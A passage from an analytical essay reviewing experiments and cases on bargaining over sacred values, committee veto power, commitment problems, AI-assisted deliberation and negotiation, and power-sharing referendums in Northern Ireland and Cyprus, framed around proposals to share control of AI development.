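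Political leaders sometimes ask for the same kind of exchange. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said Israel should first apologize for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, "and then we can talk about negotiating" over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt Hamas recognized Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

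A later review, *What Sustains Wars*, concludes that business-like negotiation over intractable conflicts would probably fail. The 2007 experiments support a narrower conclusion. Offers of money softened opposition among the 54% of settlers who did not treat the land as sacred and hardened it among the other 46%. Such offers might therefore help a government that needed only a majority, but hurt one that feared violence from a determined minority.

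### Committees with a veto player

Laboratory experiments on vetoes use real money, but nothing sacred is at stake. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto Power in Committees*, compared committees in which one member had a veto with committees in which nobody did. According to Sung's *Dissertation abstract* (2007), the members had to agree on how to divide a sum of money, which shrank each time a proposal failed, by 50% in "urgent" committees and by 5% in the others.

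The underlying theory predicts that a veto is worth more when delay reduces the money available by less. Suppose a committee of three divides a sum of money by majority vote, one member has a veto, and each member is equally likely to make the next proposal. Before anyone proposes, the veto player's expected share is 43% if delay reduces the sum by half, and 84% if delay reduces it by 5%. The other two members' shares approach zero as the loss from delay approaches zero.

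In laboratory experiments, committees with a veto player took longer to agree and so wasted more money, an effect the theory does not predict. Veto players' proposals also won less support than other members' proposals. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the member who had one. They tended to favor one another in their proposals and votes, but this didn't increase their final shares.

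Sung found that veto players became especially powerful when they could also make proposals, and suggested limiting that right, for example by not letting them chair committees. If the committee keeps meeting, this limit may only slow them down. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studied committees of three that redivide a fixed sum each round. A proposal needs the support of the veto player and one other member, and if it fails, the previous division stays in force.

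The veto player can gradually take everything. Suppose the veto player has a share of 40, B and C have 30 each, and B and C think only about the current round. The veto player offers B 31 and C nothing, keeping 69, and B accepts. In the next round, C will accept as little as 1, so the veto player offers C 1 and B nothing, keeping 99. Members who think ahead demand more for their votes, which slows this process but doesn't stop it in the equilibrium Nunnari describes. The others are safe only if the veto player can never make a proposal.

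Nunnari's laboratory committees mostly behaved this way. Most divisions gave money only to the veto player and one partner. The veto player's share rose over time, and it rose faster when members had less reason to care about later rounds. Only divisions that gave most of the money to the veto player were stable.

These experiments are a poor guide to Stormont and Belgium, where both main groups have vetoes. They are closer to Forethought's proposed AI project, where only the United States could block a major decision alone. But the participants bargained only over money, and two weaker members who shared a moral conviction might be harder to play off against each other.

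### Commitment problems in the laboratory

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested Fearon's model of shifting power on 72 students. In each round, player A offered player B a share of one dollar. If B refused, a lottery gave one of them that dollar and the dollar from every later round, and both paid 20 cents. A had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on. Half the students played games with a 30% chance of continuing after each round, and the other half had a 70% chance.

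In Fearon's model, a longer future makes a fight more likely, even though repeated contact usually helps people cooperate. With the figures Tingley chose, B should accept a first offer of 73 cents or more in the short games and refuse even the whole dollar in the long ones. The table gives the percentage of first-round offers that B refused when the students had already been through the experiment once.

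| Size of first offer | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 63% |
| At least 50 cents | 45% | 61% |
| At least 70 cents | 35% | 61% |

The evidence is weak when all offers are combined, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. It is much stronger for generous offers, where the theory predicts the clearest difference. The overall gap appeared only with practice. The first time through, the students refused 55% of offers in the short games and 54% in the long ones.

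The experiment therefore supports Fearon's mechanism, but the students often departed from the model. In the long games they accepted more than a third of the offers, although under the model they should have refused them all. In the short games A offered too little, 63 cents on average, so many of those fights were not caused by a commitment problem. Even the long games averaged just over three rounds, and the stakes were small, with students earning about $24 in total, including $10 for turning up. Nobody could offer an enforceable promise, and Tingley left it to later experiments to test whether talking or an outside institution would prevent the fights.

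### Agreement on a statement

A newer group of experiments uses AI to help people find common ground. The best known is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. The members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
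2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winners.
4. The members rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system produces revised statements, and the members vote again.

The tests involved 5,734 people in Britain, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), and each question took about 15 minutes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements gave minorities more weight than that. Tessler and colleagues credit the simulated election with most of the success.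 Designers could easily change its rules, for example to give minorities more weight deliberately.

Critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organized to produce consensus. People may also not want to take part. In a study of 1,850 Germans described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, participants were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already skeptical of the technology. They were responding to the idea, without seeing what such a system produces.

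*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, conducted with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The process combined language models with a ranking method that favors statements popular on both sides. It ended with joint statements that at least 84% of participants on each side supported, far more than Stormont's rules for cross-community consent require. But the participants already worked for peace, unlike most of those in the 2007 survey. Their statements also included demands addressed to world leaders, and people agree more easily on what a third party should do than on what each side should give up.

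None of these studies tested a binding bargain, in which each side gives up something it wants and needs to know that the other will do the same. Agreeing to a statement requires very little sacrifice, since someone can endorse a paragraph about the voting age and lose nothing if everybody ignores it.

### AI agents that speak for people

AI agents that speak for absent people need to represent them accurately. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public platform where an agent interviews its user, remembers the answers, and joins debates on the user's behalf. By May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 debates with 159 agents.

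The agents' opinions were too much alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents that knew more about their users did not write more distinctive opinions, and agents from outside the platform, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similarity is an imperfect measure of accuracy. Still, if agents default to what their models would produce for any user, they may reach an agreement that the people they represent would reject.

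*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains pairs of agents with conflicting instructions to settle on one plan, and counts an agreement only if both explicitly accept the same plan. The 25 pairs are meant to represent tensions in values, but the instructions include minimizing every risk, adding humor, and spending heavily on the best tools. No person's convictions are involved, and a compromise between caution and humor is much easier to imagine than one between rival religions.

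### AI agents that make deals

Language models have been poor at the give-and-take that moral trade requires. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents bargain over several issues at once. The agents understood early what the other side wanted, but often made concessions without getting something they valued in return. Opening offers affected the final deal more than the agents' priorities did. Making the agents state what they wanted in return for each concession did not produce more efficient deals.

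AI agents may also concede too easily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o, now an old model, gained about as much as people did. People mostly looked for fair exchanges, while the agents made generous offers that the other side was likely to accept. An opponent who noticed this could exploit it.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models spent a week buying and selling real belongings for employees in the company's San Francisco office. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 people took part and that the deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Sellers represented by a stronger model, Opus 4.5, earned $2.68 more per item than those with the weaker Haiku 4.5, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. People with the weaker model didn't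 clearly notice their disadvantage. A difference of roughly 12% matters little when colleagues are trading used goods, but two groups dividing something important would have good reason to insist on equally capable negotiators, and they might not be able to tell whether one negotiator was weaker.

An AI can also act as a mediator. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a model talks to both parties in confidence and proposes a replacement deal that becomes binding only if both accept it. Because the model never bargains for either side, its weakness as a negotiator matters less. Confidentiality also lets the parties reveal their priorities without giving the other side an advantage, although they could still gain by lying to the mediator. This comes closer to a real settlement than the Habermas Machine does, but two participants in an experiment are much easier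 to bind to a deal than two armed groups.

### When voters decide on power-sharing

Referendums also measure opinion, but voters have to live with the result. In May 1998, 71% of voters in Northern Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement, on a turnout of 81%. Exit polls suggested that nearly all Catholics voted for it, but only slightly more than half of Protestants. Unionist consent was more fragile than the overall result implied. The Democratic Unionist Party, which had campaigned against the agreement, had become the largest unionist party by the end of 2003.

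In April 2004, Greek and Turkish Cypriots voted separately on a United Nations plan for a federation with a shared presidential council, whose decisions would need support from both sides. About 65% of Turkish Cypriots voted for the plan and 76% of Greek Cypriots voted against it. Greek Cypriots objected to the continued presence of Turkish troops and to limits on how many refugees could go home. They would also be much better off than Turkish Cypriots if the plan failed, because Cyprus was due to join the European Union a week later whatever the result, and without a deal the Turkish Cypriot north would miss most of the benefits. A group that expected to lead in AI would be in a similar position to the Greek Cypriots if it had to vote on sharing control.
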